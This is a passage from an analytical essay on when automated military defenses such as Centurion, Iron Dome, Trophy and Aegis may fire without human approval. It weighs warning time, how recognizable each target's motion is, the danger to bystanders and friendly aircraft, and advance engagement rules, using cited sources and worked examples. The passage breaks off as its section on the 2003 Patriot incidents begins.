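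A second danger would remain even if recognition were perfect. The computer may correctly identify a mortar round while a helicopter is flying behind it, in the path of the bullets, and the round's motion doesn't reveal the helicopter. Martin's presentation calls for "no-engage sectors", directions in which the gun may not fire, which operators can change as the situation changes. A computer could enforce these sectors without a person, but only if it had the position of every friendly aircraft, which is harder to get than the track of one shell.

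None of the three articles gives aircraft behind the target as a reason for requiring approval, so that explanation is an inference from the sectors and the special ammunition. Alperin's article suggests a more ordinary reason for checking tracks carefully, since the sergeant in charge of the operations center said he didn't want to set off alarms and send people running for cover for nothing.

The crews also had time to get approval before firing. In the example with drag, the round takes about 17 seconds to come within 1.5 kilometers of its landing point, which is roughly the gun's effective range if the naval figure applies, and another 11 seconds to hit. That is enough time for a trained crew to approve a shot, though a shorter flight or a large barrage would leave less. Centurion is therefore good evidence that a clear kinematic signature isn't sufficient for automatic fire. It is weaker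 evidence against the warning-time explanation, which predicts that armed forces will keep a person involved when there is time.

### Why Centurion has fewer kinds of target

According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the land-based Centurion can engage only incoming projectiles, while the naval version can also defend a ship against surface craft such as fast attack boats. They suggest this is mainly because the risk of collateral damage and of firing at the wrong target is greater on land.

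The Army trained its crews to fire the land-based gun only on mortars or rockets in the threat zone, but this restriction doesn't seem to be technical. Martin promoted the gun for defending valuable sites against slow aircraft and surface threats as well as rockets, and it carried an infrared camera for identifying them.

But the Army may have bought the gun just to stop the rockets and mortars that were hitting its bases. An inland base faces no attack boats, and the Army already had Avenger and Stinger missiles to use against aircraft. Boulanin and Verbruggen's suggestion is plausible, but they cite no document in which the Army gives wrongful engagement as its reason.

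The Army's rules for the other weapons show that it worries about such errors. The U.S. Army manual requires crews in defensive operations to identify every aircraft by sight before engaging it. Restricting Centurion to shells and rockets avoids most of that problem, since its intended targets have nobody aboard. The Army still uses the gun this way. *Phalanx Weapon System Conducts Pre-Action Calibration Firing Exercise at Al-Tanf Garrison* (Brown, 2025) describes an American artillery unit test-firing one at a base in Syria in February 2025.

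### Iron Dome: deciding which rockets to ignore

Iron Dome uses the landing-point test to defend towns and cities. According to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a battery has a radar, a command center and three or four launchers, each with up to 20 Tamir interceptors. A battery can defend up to 150 square kilometers. By recent estimates, each interceptor costs $40,000 to $50,000, so firing at every rocket would be expensive.

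The Israeli military had observed that only about a quarter of the rockets fired by Hamas and other groups in Gaza landed where they could hurt people. Chanoch Levin, who led the Iron Dome project at the arms company Rafael, recalls in Moment's *Inside the Iron Dome* (2018) that his team therefore decided to let the others fall rather than intercept them.

Officials decide in advance which areas Iron Dome will protect, based on population and strategic importance. The radar tracks each new rocket, and the command system identifies its type and predicts where it will land. Mitchell explains in *Iron Dome*, drawing on interviews with the system's makers, that it doesn't fire if the predicted landing point is outside every protected area.

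When a rocket threatens a protected area, the software looks for the best place to intercept it. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* reports that it calculates more than 800 possible intercepts for each target within a few seconds. It tries to destroy the rocket outside the protected areas while avoiding no-fire zones and friendly aircraft. Sometimes the only possible intercept is over a populated area. The makers told Mitchell that this is still better than letting the rocket land, but debris from one interception over greater Tel Aviv had just set a car on fire.

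CSIS collected figures from three conflicts, based largely on claims by Israeli officials:

| Conflict | Rockets and mortar shells fired at Israel | Judged threatening | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Not given | 400 | 85% |
| Summer 2014 | 4,500 | About 800 | 735 (about 92%) |
| May 2021 | More than 4,000 | 1,500 | 1,428 (95%) |

In 2014, the landing-point test ruled out 3,700 rockets and shells, more than four-fifths of the total. Firing one interceptor at each of them would have cost about $150 million to $185 million at the prices CSIS gives. The 2021 figures are less certain. Officials claimed a 90 percent success rate, other analyses give a higher one, and between a fifth and a third of the rockets fell short of Israel.

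These percentages measure how often Iron Dome hits the rockets it tries to intercept, not how well it chooses which ones to intercept. If the computer wrongly predicted that a rocket would land in a field and the rocket hit a house, that wouldn't count as a failed interception. None of the published figures includes the rate of such mistakes, which matters as much as the rate of failed interceptions because the system may leave someone undefended.

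More recent figures are vaguer, even though the fighting has been much heavier. *Iron Dome's next leap* (Bihler, 2026), a report on upgrade tests, cites a June 2026 Israeli Defense Ministry statement that the system had intercepted thousands of rockets and other aerial threats during the war, but it gives no success rate. Ynet's *Iron Beam laser system is about to rewrite air defense* gives interception rates of 90 to 95 percent against rockets, but for Iron Dome and the longer-range Arrow system together. The defenses stopped only about half of the drones in time.

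Counts of launches can't fill the gap, because they don't separate the rockets that Iron Dome deliberately ignored from those it tried and failed to stop. The Israeli military counted 31,000 launches at Israel from all fronts over the three years to October 2026, according to HaCohen (2026), *100,000 Targets Attacked, 31,000 Launches at Israel*. In June, the Israeli minister Gideon Sa'ar said that Hezbollah alone had launched more than 7,000 missiles since March, according to Israel National News' *Sa’ar* (2026).

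### Who approves an Iron Dome launch

Accounts of the operator's role contradict one another. According to Defense Update, the software proposes a firing plan for the operator to approve, and the launch follows immediately after approval. The operator can also choose a different plan or a particular launcher. Israel Today, which interviewed an operator, reports that soldiers always make the final decision to shoot. A Ynet profile of Israeli air-defense soldiers also describes them approving interceptions with only seconds to decide.

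Moment's account of the system's development is nearly the opposite. Short-range rockets and mortars from Gaza would allow less than 15 seconds for a decision, so the engineers left it entirely to an automated system. Five soldiers would monitor the system from a trailer near the launchers, but they would not have time to press a button for each launch.

The two descriptions probably refer to different modes, one in which an operator approves each target and one in which the system fires automatically under supervision. Natan Barak, whose company built the command system, told Mitchell that it can work automatically but lets operators intervene in several ways. In the same article, the head of the project describes an operator pressing "confirm" before the software chooses the moment of launch. How often Israeli crews use each mode isn't public, so Israel Today's "always" is too strong, as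 is any claim that Iron Dome normally fires without approval.

If crews do use the automatic mode for the shortest flights, Mitchell's interviews support the explanation that they do so because there is so little warning time. At the shortest ranges, Barak said, the system has less than a second to launch an interceptor after detecting a rocket and establishing that it will hit a protected area. The reason can't be that those rockets are easier to recognize, because a rocket fired at Tel Aviv follows the same kind of ballistic trajectory as one fired at Sderot, a town beside Gaza, and its longer flight gives the radar more time to measure it.

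An operator can't make a meaningful choice in that time, so people have to make the important decisions earlier, when they mark out the areas to defend and the airspace where aircraft may be flying. Barak said that policymakers and the Air Force settle most questions beforehand, and that very few remain once an interception begins.

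## Trophy and other vehicle defenses: too little time for anyone to approve

When someone nearby fires a rocket-propelled grenade, a small unguided rocket launched from the shoulder, a tank crew may have less than half a second to respond, even less time than an Iron Dome crew has. An active protection system is a point defense that tries to stop such a rocket, or a guided anti-tank missile, just before it hits the vehicle. Boulanin and Verbruggen found 17 models that fire at the incoming projectile, the oldest from 1978. All 17 were designed to do everything from detection to firing without a person.

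### From detection to interception

Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael, has four radar antennas around the turret and two rotating launchers, according to Lappin's *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats*. According to the makers' *Trophy datasheet*, the radar detects and classifies an object, then a computer tracks it, calculates where to intercept it and alerts the crew. If the object endangers the vehicle, the system fires.

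Trophy fires a few explosively formed projectiles, which are metal slugs that an explosive charge shapes and throws. A Rafael executive told Breaking Defense that Trophy aims them at one point on the warhead to disable it before it can detonate. Israel's Iron Fist uses optics as well as radar and fires an explosive projectile. The American Iron Curtain shoots downward at the rocket once it is inches from the vehicle.

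### Less than half a second

This table shows how long a crew would have at several launch distances, using plausible round figures for speed.

| Projectile | Speed | Launch distance | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 250 m/s | 50 m | 0.2 s |
| Rocket | 250 m/s | 100 m | 0.4 s |
| Rocket | 250 m/s | 300 m | 1.2 s |
| Guided missile | 200 m/s | 4,000 m | 20 s |

A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. In that time, a rocket fired from 100 meters away covers about 62 meters. This leaves 0.15 seconds for the radar to detect the rocket, the computer to track it, the launcher to turn and the countermeasure to reach it. The person would also have checked only that the light was on. Nobody in the tank can meaningfully approve this shot, whereas a ship's crew may have tens of seconds to consider a missile.

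The system's reaction time also limits how close a shot it can stop. *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (Congressional Research Service, 2016) cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a rocket-propelled grenade only if it is fired from at least 30 to 100 meters away. This is consistent with the table, since a rocket at 250 meters per second flies 75 meters in that time. The same estimate gives a minimum of 400 meters for a typical anti-tank missile. That figure must allow for more than reaction time, because a missile would have to fly at over 1,300 meters per second to cover 400 meters in 300 milliseconds.

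The Russian Konkurs, the guided missile in the table, leaves much more time. If one were fired from its full range of 4 kilometers and the radar detected it soon after launch, the crew would have many seconds to decide. Boulanin and Verbruggen say all 17 systems are automated because a person wouldn't have time to authorize or supervise an engagement. This explanation fits a rocket fired from across a street better than a missile fired from 4 kilometers away. Engineers probably automated the response to both because a crew can't know which will come next.

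### Telling a rocket from a bullet, a bird or a near miss

A tank in combat is surrounded by bullets and fragments, and a system that fired at all of them would waste its ammunition and endanger people nearby. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, active protection systems identify threats much as Phalanx does, by speed and trajectory. They show Russia's Arena as an example and say all 17 systems work in more or less the same way, so Arena presumably uses speed and trajectory too.

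Filtering by speed alone would exclude many harmless objects. A rifle bullet leaves the muzzle at roughly 800 to 900 meters per second, and few birds fly faster than 30. A hypothetical filter that accepted only objects moving at 50 to 500 meters per second would reject both. A fragment or a bullet from far away might slow down enough to pass, but its radar echo would be much weaker than a rocket's.

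Vehicle defenses use a round's predicted path to tell near misses from hits. Most systems define a protected zone around the vehicle and try to intercept any round they predict will enter it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Suppose someone fires a rocket from 100 meters away, 5 degrees off the line to the vehicle's center. It will pass 8.7 meters from the center, and after a tenth of a second its bearing will have shifted by 1.7 degrees. A rocket only 1 degree off, which will probably hit, shifts by 0.3 degrees in the same time. The computer has to measure this difference very quickly, but the geometry is simple.

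The claims about how well Trophy distinguishes threats from other objects come from the companies that sell it. Leonardo DRS's *Trophy Active Protection System*, a product page by Rafael's American partner, advertises an "extremely low false alarm rate" but gives no number. It also states that Trophy engages only threats that endanger the vehicle. Breaking Defense notes that the computer must ignore bullets and a bird landing on the turret, but doesn't explain how.

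Whatever the exact criteria are, a rocket's motion is distinctive. Hardly any crewed aircraft flies at 250 meters per second, a few meters above the ground, straight at a tank. A friendly jet's flight can much more easily resemble that of an anti-ship missile.

### Results in combat and in trials

The Soviet Union's Drozd, the first active protection system in service, reportedly had an 80 percent success rate against rocket-propelled grenades in Afghanistan. Israel began fitting Trophy to its Merkava tanks in late 2010, and it made its first combat interception near the Gaza border in March 2011. Reuters' *New defence system stops rocket strike on Israeli tank* (2011) identifies the projectile as a rocket-propelled grenade, while DefenceTalk's *First Anti Tank Missile Interception for the Trophy System* calls it an anti-tank missile. The soldiers had switched the system on before the attack,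 and an Israeli officer told the army's news service that they weren't even sure anyone had fired a missile at them.

In Lebanon in 2006, before Israel's tanks had Trophy, anti-tank missiles hit about 50 Merkavas and penetrated about 20, causing 23 crew casualties. In Gaza in 2014, no Israeli tank was confirmed destroyed. The Congressional Research Service quotes an analysis that credits Trophy for the improvement, along with the vehicles' armor and probably Israeli tactics. The enemy was also different, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement was due to Trophy.

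In 2017, the U.S. Army conducted 46 live-fire tests of Trophy, mostly on a tank hull and turret that couldn't power the system. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that Trophy countered two of the three classes of threat tested, but that conditions were easy and Rafael had considerable control. In the 29 tests of basic performance, the program manager changed or dropped any shot that Rafael didn't expect Trophy to stop. Breaking Defense reports that American testers fired at a Trophy-equipped tank 48 times without a kill. This probably refers to the same trials, and if so, the easy conditions and Rafael's control make the result much less impressive.

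Later trials were harder. By September 2019, the Army and Marine Corps had conducted 62 more live-fire tests, some with rain, concrete walls or background clutter, according to DOT&E. Another 39 followed in 2022, some with gunfire, nearby vehicles and a turning turret. DOT&E's *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley* reports that Trophy intercepted most of the threats. In 2023, DOT&E judged Trophy effective except at certain ranges and in certain types of engagement, and left the details to classified reports.

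The tests with gunfire and clutter are the most relevant to recognition, because they could show whether the radar mistakes other objects for a rocket. The public accounts give interception results but no rate of false firings, so they are stronger evidence that Trophy stops rockets than that it ignores everything else.

### People beside the vehicle

Destroying an incoming rocket kills nobody aboard it, but it can endanger people near the vehicle. Soldiers often walk beside tanks, and in a city civilians may be close by. Fragments from both the countermeasure and the warhead it strikes can hit them. The Congressional Research Service reports that automatic launch adds to concern about this danger, because nobody checks the surroundings before the shot. The United States and Israel have tended to choose countermeasures that reduce the danger without eliminating it.

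A Rafael executive told Breaking Defense that even if the incoming warhead explodes, the risk of harm to nearby soldiers or civilians is less than 1 percent. The article doesn't specify how close these people are or how many there are. If the risk is per explosion, 1 percent would mean a 63 percent chance that at least one of a hundred explosions hurts somebody. The executive also said that Trophy had intercepted missiles while commanders had their heads out of the hatch, without injuring them. The US Marine Corps, however, expected to need extra armor to protect exposed crew members from Trophy's blast.

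Seven of the American tests in 2017 measured the fragments that might hit soldiers on foot. Public reports don't give the results. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a report that Trophy caused no civilian casualties in Gaza in 2014, but note that little is known about such systems' effects on civilians or the rules for using them.

Armies can manage the danger by deciding when and in which directions the system may fire. A crew can switch the whole system off near infantry or civilians, but the vehicle then loses its protection where an ambush may be most likely. Rafael advertises a safety zone for friendly troops that users can define in advance. Sergeants who tried Iron Fist on the Bradley, an American troop carrier, asked for a way to put individual protection zones on standby while soldiers climb in and out. According to the Rafael executive, Israeli infantry still take cover behind tanks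 that have Trophy.

A tank's crew can't supervise Trophy as closely as a ship's crew can supervise its defenses. They can turn the system off, but they can't stop a particular shot once a rocket has been fired at the tank. On an uncrewed vehicle, Trophy reportedly shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator, so it doesn't keep firing when nobody can turn it off.

Army officials argued that an incoming projectile might do much more collateral damage than the small countermeasure fired at it. That is reasonable when a rocket is really coming, but a false firing endangers bystanders without preventing an explosion.

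### What delayed the American purchase

A tank crew has too little time to approve the shot, and a rocket is easy to recognize by its motion. Either fact could explain why armies let Trophy fire without approval, so we can't tell which one does unless the armies' own reasons show it.

One argument is that if no one has time to approve a shot, an army must either let a computer fire or do without the protection. American policy on autonomous weapons makes a similar allowance for urgent attacks. But the lack of time doesn't show which choice is better. The United States worked on active protection from the 1950s and chose to do without it for decades, though crews had no more time to react to rockets then than they do now. South Korea's K2 tank has only the soft-kill part of its system, which includes measures such as smoke grenades that hide the tank, according to Asian Military Review's *Shielding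 Armour*.

Concern about bystanders was one reason for the American delay. In 2006, the Army preferred a system that Raytheon was developing, partly because it expected that system to cause less collateral damage than Trophy. After later tests of several systems, ordered by Congress, the Army concluded that none was mature enough and that it had no tactics for using them. In 2013, American, British and Canadian evaluators still judged active protection too risky.

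By 2016, Army officials were saying that the risks hadn't changed since then but the threats had. That October, the Army ordered the rapid purchase of active protection for some of its armored vehicles. The increased need for protection explains this decision well, but it had always been impossible for anyone to approve a shot in time.

Doubts about recognition are much less prominent in the record. The Congressional Research Service lists five proposed criteria for a successful system: it should work fast enough, resist countermeasures, minimize the threat to friendly forces and civilians, fit the vehicle and be affordable. The list doesn't include a limit on false firings or a requirement for a person's approval. The Army rejected Iron Curtain for reasons other than recognition. DOT&E reported that the vehicle's armor was regularly damaged even when the interception succeeded. Iron Fist's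 early problems were mainly countermeasures that failed to explode and power failures in the launcher.

This silence may reflect confidence in the signature, but it doesn't prove it, since classified reports may discuss false firings at length. Armies probably needed that confidence and took it for granted. An army could hardly use a system that fired at passing birds while infantry stood beside it, however little time the crew had. Armies didn't require approval for each shot because there was too little time, and the distinctive motion makes firing without approval less dangerous.

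### Extending the systems to drones

More armies are buying Trophy. *New Trophy deal expands defensive suite’s Leopard 2 A8 tank user base* (Greenberg, 2026) reports a $351 million order for tanks in Lithuania, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Croatia. South Korea's Hanwha planned trials of a new vehicle defense system for December 2026, at first on a stationary setup (Sengupta, 2026, *Hanwha Systems APS set for trials*).

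TWZ's *Marine Amphibious Combat Vehicles To Get Missile-Swatting Active Protection Systems* reports that many existing active protection systems can already shoot down drones or are being modified to do so. Rafael has upgraded Trophy against drones and missiles that attack from above, but declined to explain how the defense against attacks from above works, according to a report quoted in TWZ's *Trophy Armored Vehicle Protection System Gains New Ability To Defeat Drones*. In October 2026, Israel Aerospace Industries introduced HawkGuard, which intercepts drones without an explosive warhead, according to Israel National News' *IAI unveils new drone interception system*. Avoiding explosives should reduce the danger to people nearby, though falling debris could still hurt them.

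Drones weaken both reasons for automatic fire. A drone approaching at 30 meters per second takes 3.3 seconds to cover 100 meters, about eight times as long as the rocket, and a radar may detect it much farther away. Its speed is also closer to a bird's, so a minimum speed that excludes birds may exclude the drone. Egozi reports in *AI Supercharges Rafael’s TROPHY Active Protection System* that Rafael has added AI to Trophy's detection and classification. If so, Trophy may no longer recognize its targets by speed and trajectory alone.

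## Aegis: commanders write the conditions for automatic fire in advance

A tank's defenses deal only with objects about to hit the tank. Aegis, the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, also protects the ships around it, so its crew has to assess aircraft and missiles while they are still far away, and most of the aircraft are harmless. Aegis can fire without a person approving the target, but only after the ship's captain has approved and switched on a rule defining which tracks it may fire at.

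The Navy first deployed Aegis in 1983 aboard the cruiser Ticonderoga, according to *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article for the Navy laboratory that helps develop and test the system. In CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan explains that the Navy's older weapons could not have stopped many anti-ship missiles attacking a group of ships at almost the same time. The Navy therefore worried about how many missiles might arrive together, as well as how fast each one flew.

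### Why defending a wide area is harder

Phalanx can ignore anything that doesn't endanger its own ship, but an Aegis ship may also have to defend others. A missile aimed at an aircraft carrier 10 kilometers away, for example, may never come near the Aegis ship. Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, distinguishes self-defense, in which the ship that shoots is the one under attack, from area defense, in which the ship protects others.

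Harmless aircraft are much more likely to fly toward a large defended area than toward a single ship. Suppose aircraft 100 kilometers from a ship are flying in random directions. About 1 in 300 will be heading within 0.6 degrees of the direct line to the ship, close enough to pass within 1 kilometer of it. About 1 in 16 will be heading within 11.5 degrees, close enough to pass within 20 kilometers. A test of direction alone would therefore pick out about 20 times as many aircraft for a defended area with a 20-kilometer radius as for the ship.

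The radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. Many of these may be airliners. Whitely's *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (2001) describes the related Ship Self-Defense System, which the Navy uses on aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. He says crews often work close to shore on peacekeeping missions, where an attacker can hide among local air traffic. They are also under strict rules of engagement, the orders that set when they may use force. The software's engagement rules have to stay within those orders.

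Long range gives an Aegis crew more time. An aircraft flying at 250 meters per second takes almost seven minutes to cover 100 kilometers, long enough to send an IFF query, call the pilot by radio and compare the aircraft's position with known air routes. The crew may have to handle a low-flying missile at the same time, and that missile may appear only about 28 kilometers away and arrive in a minute and a half.

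### From track to launch

Bath divides the work of a ship's combat system into detecting, controlling and engaging. To detect objects, the system combines measurements from the ship's own radars with data from other ships and aircraft, and tries to form one track for each object. Bath defines a track to include the object's position and velocity, its classification, its specific type and, where possible, its identity as friend or foe.

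The next step is to identify the object. Bath explains that the system holds "identification doctrine", rules that specify what further evidence the ship needs before it can conclusively identify a target. The actual rules aren't public, but simulations built at the Naval Postgraduate School give an idea of the evidence. Calfee (2003), in *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center*, modeled the officers who run a cruiser's air defense, after interviews with experienced practitioners. Ozkan, Rowe and colleagues (2005), in *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense*, describe how these simulated officers classify a contact. They add up weighted scores for six factors:

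- whether it is closing
- its speed
- its altitude
- the electronic signals it emits
- where it came from
- its IFF mode

Only the first three describe the object's motion.

The total score needed to call a contact hostile depends on the threat level the simulation's user sets. It is 600 at white, 500 at yellow and 450 at red. A contact that scores 460 is neutral at white, suspect at yellow and hostile at red. The weights also change with the threat level, so the same aircraft might not score 460 at all three. According to Ozkan and colleagues, the thresholds reflect expert advice and naval practice. The thresholds describe how people classify aircraft rather than how the Aegis software does it, but they show that identification can depend on the political situation as well as the track.

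The crew then has to decide which contacts to deal with first. In the 11-person team simulated in *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004), the officers give priority to contacts that are new, close or approaching, or that nobody has checked recently. One team member follows the radar, another listens for signals from other radars, and another sends IFF queries and radio warnings. The officers in charge make the final classification and order the shot.

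An Aegis ship can fire Standard Missiles at distant targets and smaller Sea Sparrow missiles at closer ones. It can also use jamming, decoys or Phalanx. According to Watermolen, operators choose the weapon, and a computer calculates when to fire and where the missile should meet the target. Most weapons need a more accurate track than identification does, so the radar may have to measure the target more often. Bath says this better track is used to determine intent, decide whether to engage, and schedule the launch. A radar can't measure intent, so people have to decide in advance what a given motion implies, or interpret it when they see it.

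### From manual to Auto-Special

The fullest public description of the firing modes is in *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons by the defense analyst Paul Scharre. He visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, where its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, had a crew demonstrate the system on simulated targets. Scharre describes four settings:

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does | Time to fire in the demonstration |
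|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the object | Carries out the engagement | Well under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Makes the final decision to fire | Less than half as long |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Must still act before the missile fires | Not given |
| Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet the rule's conditions | Can stop the engagement | A few seconds |

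Auto-Special is therefore a supervised automatic mode, while the other three settings require a person to approve each target. The name "Auto SM" is misleading, since a person still has to act before each launch.

A captain can choose different settings for different threats through separate engagement rules, which Navy crews call doctrine statements. In Scharre's example, a ship uses Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which may leave less warning. This fits the explanation based on time, but it also fits the one based on limited harm, because aircraft have people aboard.

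Ozkan and colleagues also use the name Auto-Special and describe it as automatic engagement. Their account isn't fully independent of Scharre's, because the simulation's designers interviewed experts from a branch of the same training center that Scharre visited. But the two accounts agree closely enough to establish the name and its basic meaning.

It is less certain which targets the mode may be used against. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that full automatic mode on Aegis "is reserved for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles". They cite Ozkan and colleagues, who describe Auto-Special as a way to reduce reaction time and human error when a fast anti-ship cruise missile appears very close to the ship. This describes the mode's purpose but doesn't rule out other uses. Ozkan and colleagues also mention it only in passing, in a paper about simulating air-defense teams, where Auto-Special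 was the only doctrine included in one of the simulations.

"Reserved" may still be a fair description of normal practice. Galluch associated Auto-Special with a "kill or be killed" situation, and Scharre also gives cruise missiles as the example. But Scharre calls the rules almost infinitely customizable, and neither source shows that the software would stop a captain from writing an Auto-Special rule for aircraft. If the limit exists only in practice, commanders' choices, rather than the system's design, protect aircraft from automatic fire.

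The crew in the demonstration also kept a physical check on the automatic mode. None of a ship's weapons can fire until someone turns a key called the Fire Inhibit Switch. With Auto-Special on, the tactical action officer, who was running the engagement under Galluch, turned the key just before the shot and turned it back immediately afterward. For a single expected target, this was close to per-target approval. A crew couldn't do this during a mass attack, because turning the key for every missile would lose most of the time the automatic mode saves.

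### One rule and three tracks

An engagement rule is an if-then statement about a track. The following rule is invented, as are its numbers. Aegis fires automatically if a track:

1. is less than 20 kilometers from the ship,
2. is moving at 200 to 1,000 meters per second,
3. is less than 100 meters above the sea,
4. will pass within 1 kilometer of the ship, measured horizontally, if it keeps its heading,
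5. has not returned a valid encrypted IFF reply, and
6. does not already have the identity "friendly" or "neutral".

Suppose three objects are each 15 kilometers from a ship. A missile is flying straight at the ship at 290 meters per second, 10 meters above the sea. An airliner is heading straight toward the ship at 220 meters per second, 4,000 meters up. A friendly jet with a broken transponder is flying at 250 meters per second, 60 meters up, on a path that will take it 500 meters from the ship.

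| Condition | Missile | Airliner | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Met | Met | Met |
| Speed | Met | Met | Met |
| Height | Met | Not met | Met |
| Predicted path | Met | Met | Met |
| No encrypted IFF reply | Met | Met | Met |
| Not identified as friendly or neutral | Met | Not met | Met |
| Result | Fire | Don't fire | Fire |

The airliner meets the IFF condition because airliners don't have the military's encrypted mode, but its height and its identity each rule it out. The height condition is a strong protection unless the ship is near the end of a runway, since an airliner on a normal approach descends below 100 meters only in the last two kilometers before the runway.

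The friendly jet meets the last condition only if the system doesn't know what it is. This could happen if the ship lost the jet's track behind an island and started a new one when it reappeared. If the original track had continued, the jet would have kept its friendly identity, and the rule wouldn't apply to it even after a suspicious maneuver. The captain could also exclude a corridor for returning aircraft from the rule, but firing at a missile in that corridor would then require a person's approval, which would leave the ship less protected.

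Scharre saw Galluch's crew destroy a simulated interceptor in flight after it launched automatically, so a crew may still be able to stop a mistaken shot. If the interceptor averaged 800 meters per second, it would reach the jet about 14 seconds after launch. In that time, someone would have to realize that the target was friendly and press the button.

The invented rule has no condition for radar cross-section. Neither Scharre nor Ozkan and colleagues mention it when describing automatic fire, Bath doesn't list it among the contents of a track, and it isn't one of the six factors in the simulation. Its documented effect is on detection. Calfee assumed 1 square meter for a missile, 100 for a fighter and 1,000 for an airliner to calculate the radar's chance of detecting each one. In his formula, the signal's strength compared with noise is proportional to the cross-section divided by the fourth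 power of the range. A missile must therefore be at less than a third of a fighter's distance to give as strong a signal. The real software may also use the cross-section for classification, but these sources don't establish that it does.

### The judgment comes before the track

In the example, Aegis fires at the missile under the rule, without any evidence about what the people who launched it wanted. The captain made the judgment about intent earlier, by deciding that anything moving this way, in this place and on this day, is hostile.

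Bath's account of doctrine supports this interpretation. He says the rules include what the crew knows, before any target appears, about the likely enemy, its weapons and, in general terms, how it is likely to attack. The same speed and heading can therefore call for different responses in different places. Scharre gives the example of a destroyer that uses one set of rules for Chinese missiles in the Western Pacific and another for Iranian missiles in the Persian Gulf.

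Planning begins months before the ship leaves port. Galluch told Scharre that a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the planned missions, the intelligence and the region, then recommends rules to the captain. When the ship arrives, the crew runs the rules with the Fire Inhibit Switch off to see whether any ordinary traffic would trigger them. Only the captain may activate a rule, unless the captain has delegated this power to the tactical action officer in written orders.

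Whitely tells a fictional story, adapted from a planning document, about ships with the Ship Self-Defense System in a tense gulf. An aircraft leaves the commercial traffic pattern, and its identity changes from "unknown, assumed friendly" to "unknown, assumed hostile". When the system detects missiles separating from the aircraft, the aircraft becomes "positive hostile". The officers had entered the self-defense rules earlier that evening, based on their commander's instructions and their knowledge of the threat. They engage the first targets in semi-automatic mode and the last ones automatically.

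Leaving an air route is only a change of course, which an airliner might make to avoid a storm. It counts as suspicious in the story because people had already decided what it would mean that night. A missile separating from an aircraft is much better evidence, since airliners don't launch missiles. The story illustrates how the designers expected crews to use the system, but it doesn't record an actual engagement, so it can't show that the method works.

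Galluch's habits are stronger evidence that recognizable motion isn't enough to justify automatic fire. He said he was comfortable spending months in the Gulf with no rule active, as long as the rules were tested and ready. A cruise missile flies the same way in peacetime as in war, so if its motion alone made automatic fire acceptable, a captain could leave the rule on permanently. The danger of attack and the amount of harmless traffic change much more than the missile's motion does.

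For example, suppose a rule matches every missile but also one aircraft track in 10,000, and 20,000 aircraft tracks appear in a month. The rule would match two aircraft. In a month without an attack, both automatic shots would be mistakes. In a month with 30 missiles, 30 of the 32 shots would be correct, but the two aircraft would still be in danger. If commanders cleared most of the airspace, reducing traffic to 1,000 aircraft tracks a month, the rule would match an aircraft about once in ten months. The rule is equally good at telling missiles from aircraft in all three cases.

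Galluch's reason for using automatic fire was the number of threats. A crew can fire a missile manually in less than a minute, which he thought worked well against one or two threats. But the watch has only ten or twelve people, who may also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting small boats when cruise missiles arrive from several directions. If the crew dealt with the missiles in turn and took 40 seconds for each, it could fire at only two in the minute and a half after they came over the horizon. Crews therefore prepare "saturation" rules, which the captain can activate together with one button. This supports the warning-time explanation, but the crew lacks the attention to handle many targets at once rather than the time to consider a single one.

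A captain who writes a rule treating any low, fast aircraft near the ship tonight as probably hostile is judging a whole group of aircraft, not the individual pilot. Judging a group in advance is easier to defend when the rule covers only missiles, which have no pilot to misjudge.

### Objects that nobody planned for

Scharre is doubtful mainly because nobody can anticipate every object a rule will be applied to. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied mistaken shootdowns for the US Army, told him that "what nails you is the unexpected and the surprises". Running the rules with the weapons disabled shows how they respond to peacetime traffic. But in a war, aircraft may take unusual routes, damaged jets may return without working transponders, and an enemy will look for behavior the rules don't cover.

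Adding conditions helps only with situations that someone has foreseen. Each new rule can also overlap with the others, so Galluch's crews test combinations as well as single rules. Calfee and Rowe conclude that fully automating air defense would be dangerous because geography, environment and tactics vary so much. An operator who noticed that the returning jet had a broken transponder could take that into account even if the captain had never considered that possibility, but the jet would still meet the automatic rule's conditions.

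But people have trouble with unexpected objects too. Ozkan and colleagues summarize research in which air-defense officers compared each track with a mental template and kept the template even when new data contradicted it. People, rather than automatic rules, made the decisions when the Aegis cruisers Vincennes and Gettysburg shot down harmless aircraft. An officer can depart from a plan when an object doesn't fit it, but may not notice the mismatch.

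Ozkan and colleagues describe one simulation that reached the same final identifications as the experts who tested it, about ten times as fast. The scenarios contained only a few tracks, and the designers had programmed both the aircraft's behavior and the cues for identifying them. This is evidence that software can match people in situations its designers expected, but it doesn't show how well either would identify an aircraft that behaved in a way the designers hadn't expected.

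## Patriot in 2003: friendly jets classified as missiles by their flight paths

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defense system destroyed two friendly jets after its computers reported incoming missiles. Three airmen died. One jet had moved in a way that fit the computer's criteria for a missile, and the other was near a missile track that interference had probably created.

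A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers for guided interceptors, and a control station where the crew see objects as symbols on a screen. The battery needs human approval for each target in semi-automatic mode and operates under human supervision in automatic mode.

### An automatic mode from a different kind of defense

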